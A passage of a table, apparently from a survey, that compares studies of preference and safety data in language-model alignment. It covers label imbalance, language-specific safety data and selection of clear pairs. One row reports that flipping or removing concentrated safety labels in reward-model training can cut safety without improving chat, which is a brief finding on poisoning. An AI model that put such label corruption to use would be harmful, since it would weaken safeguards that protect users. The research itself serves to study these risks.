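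| Lin and Brown, imbalance | Mix of users and weight on the learned reward, together | Method along each curve | Correct labels in the wrong proportions can move a whole trade-off curve |
| Shi and colleagues | Which safety labels are flipped or removed | Reward model training | Concentrated errors can reduce safety without improving chat |
| *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* | Data quality, with or without DPO | Language, type of task | Adding silver data made no difference to refusals after DPO |
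| Plaut | Training goals and their order, two values of β | Rule for selecting clear pairs | Clear labels don't guarantee a model that is both safe and helpful |
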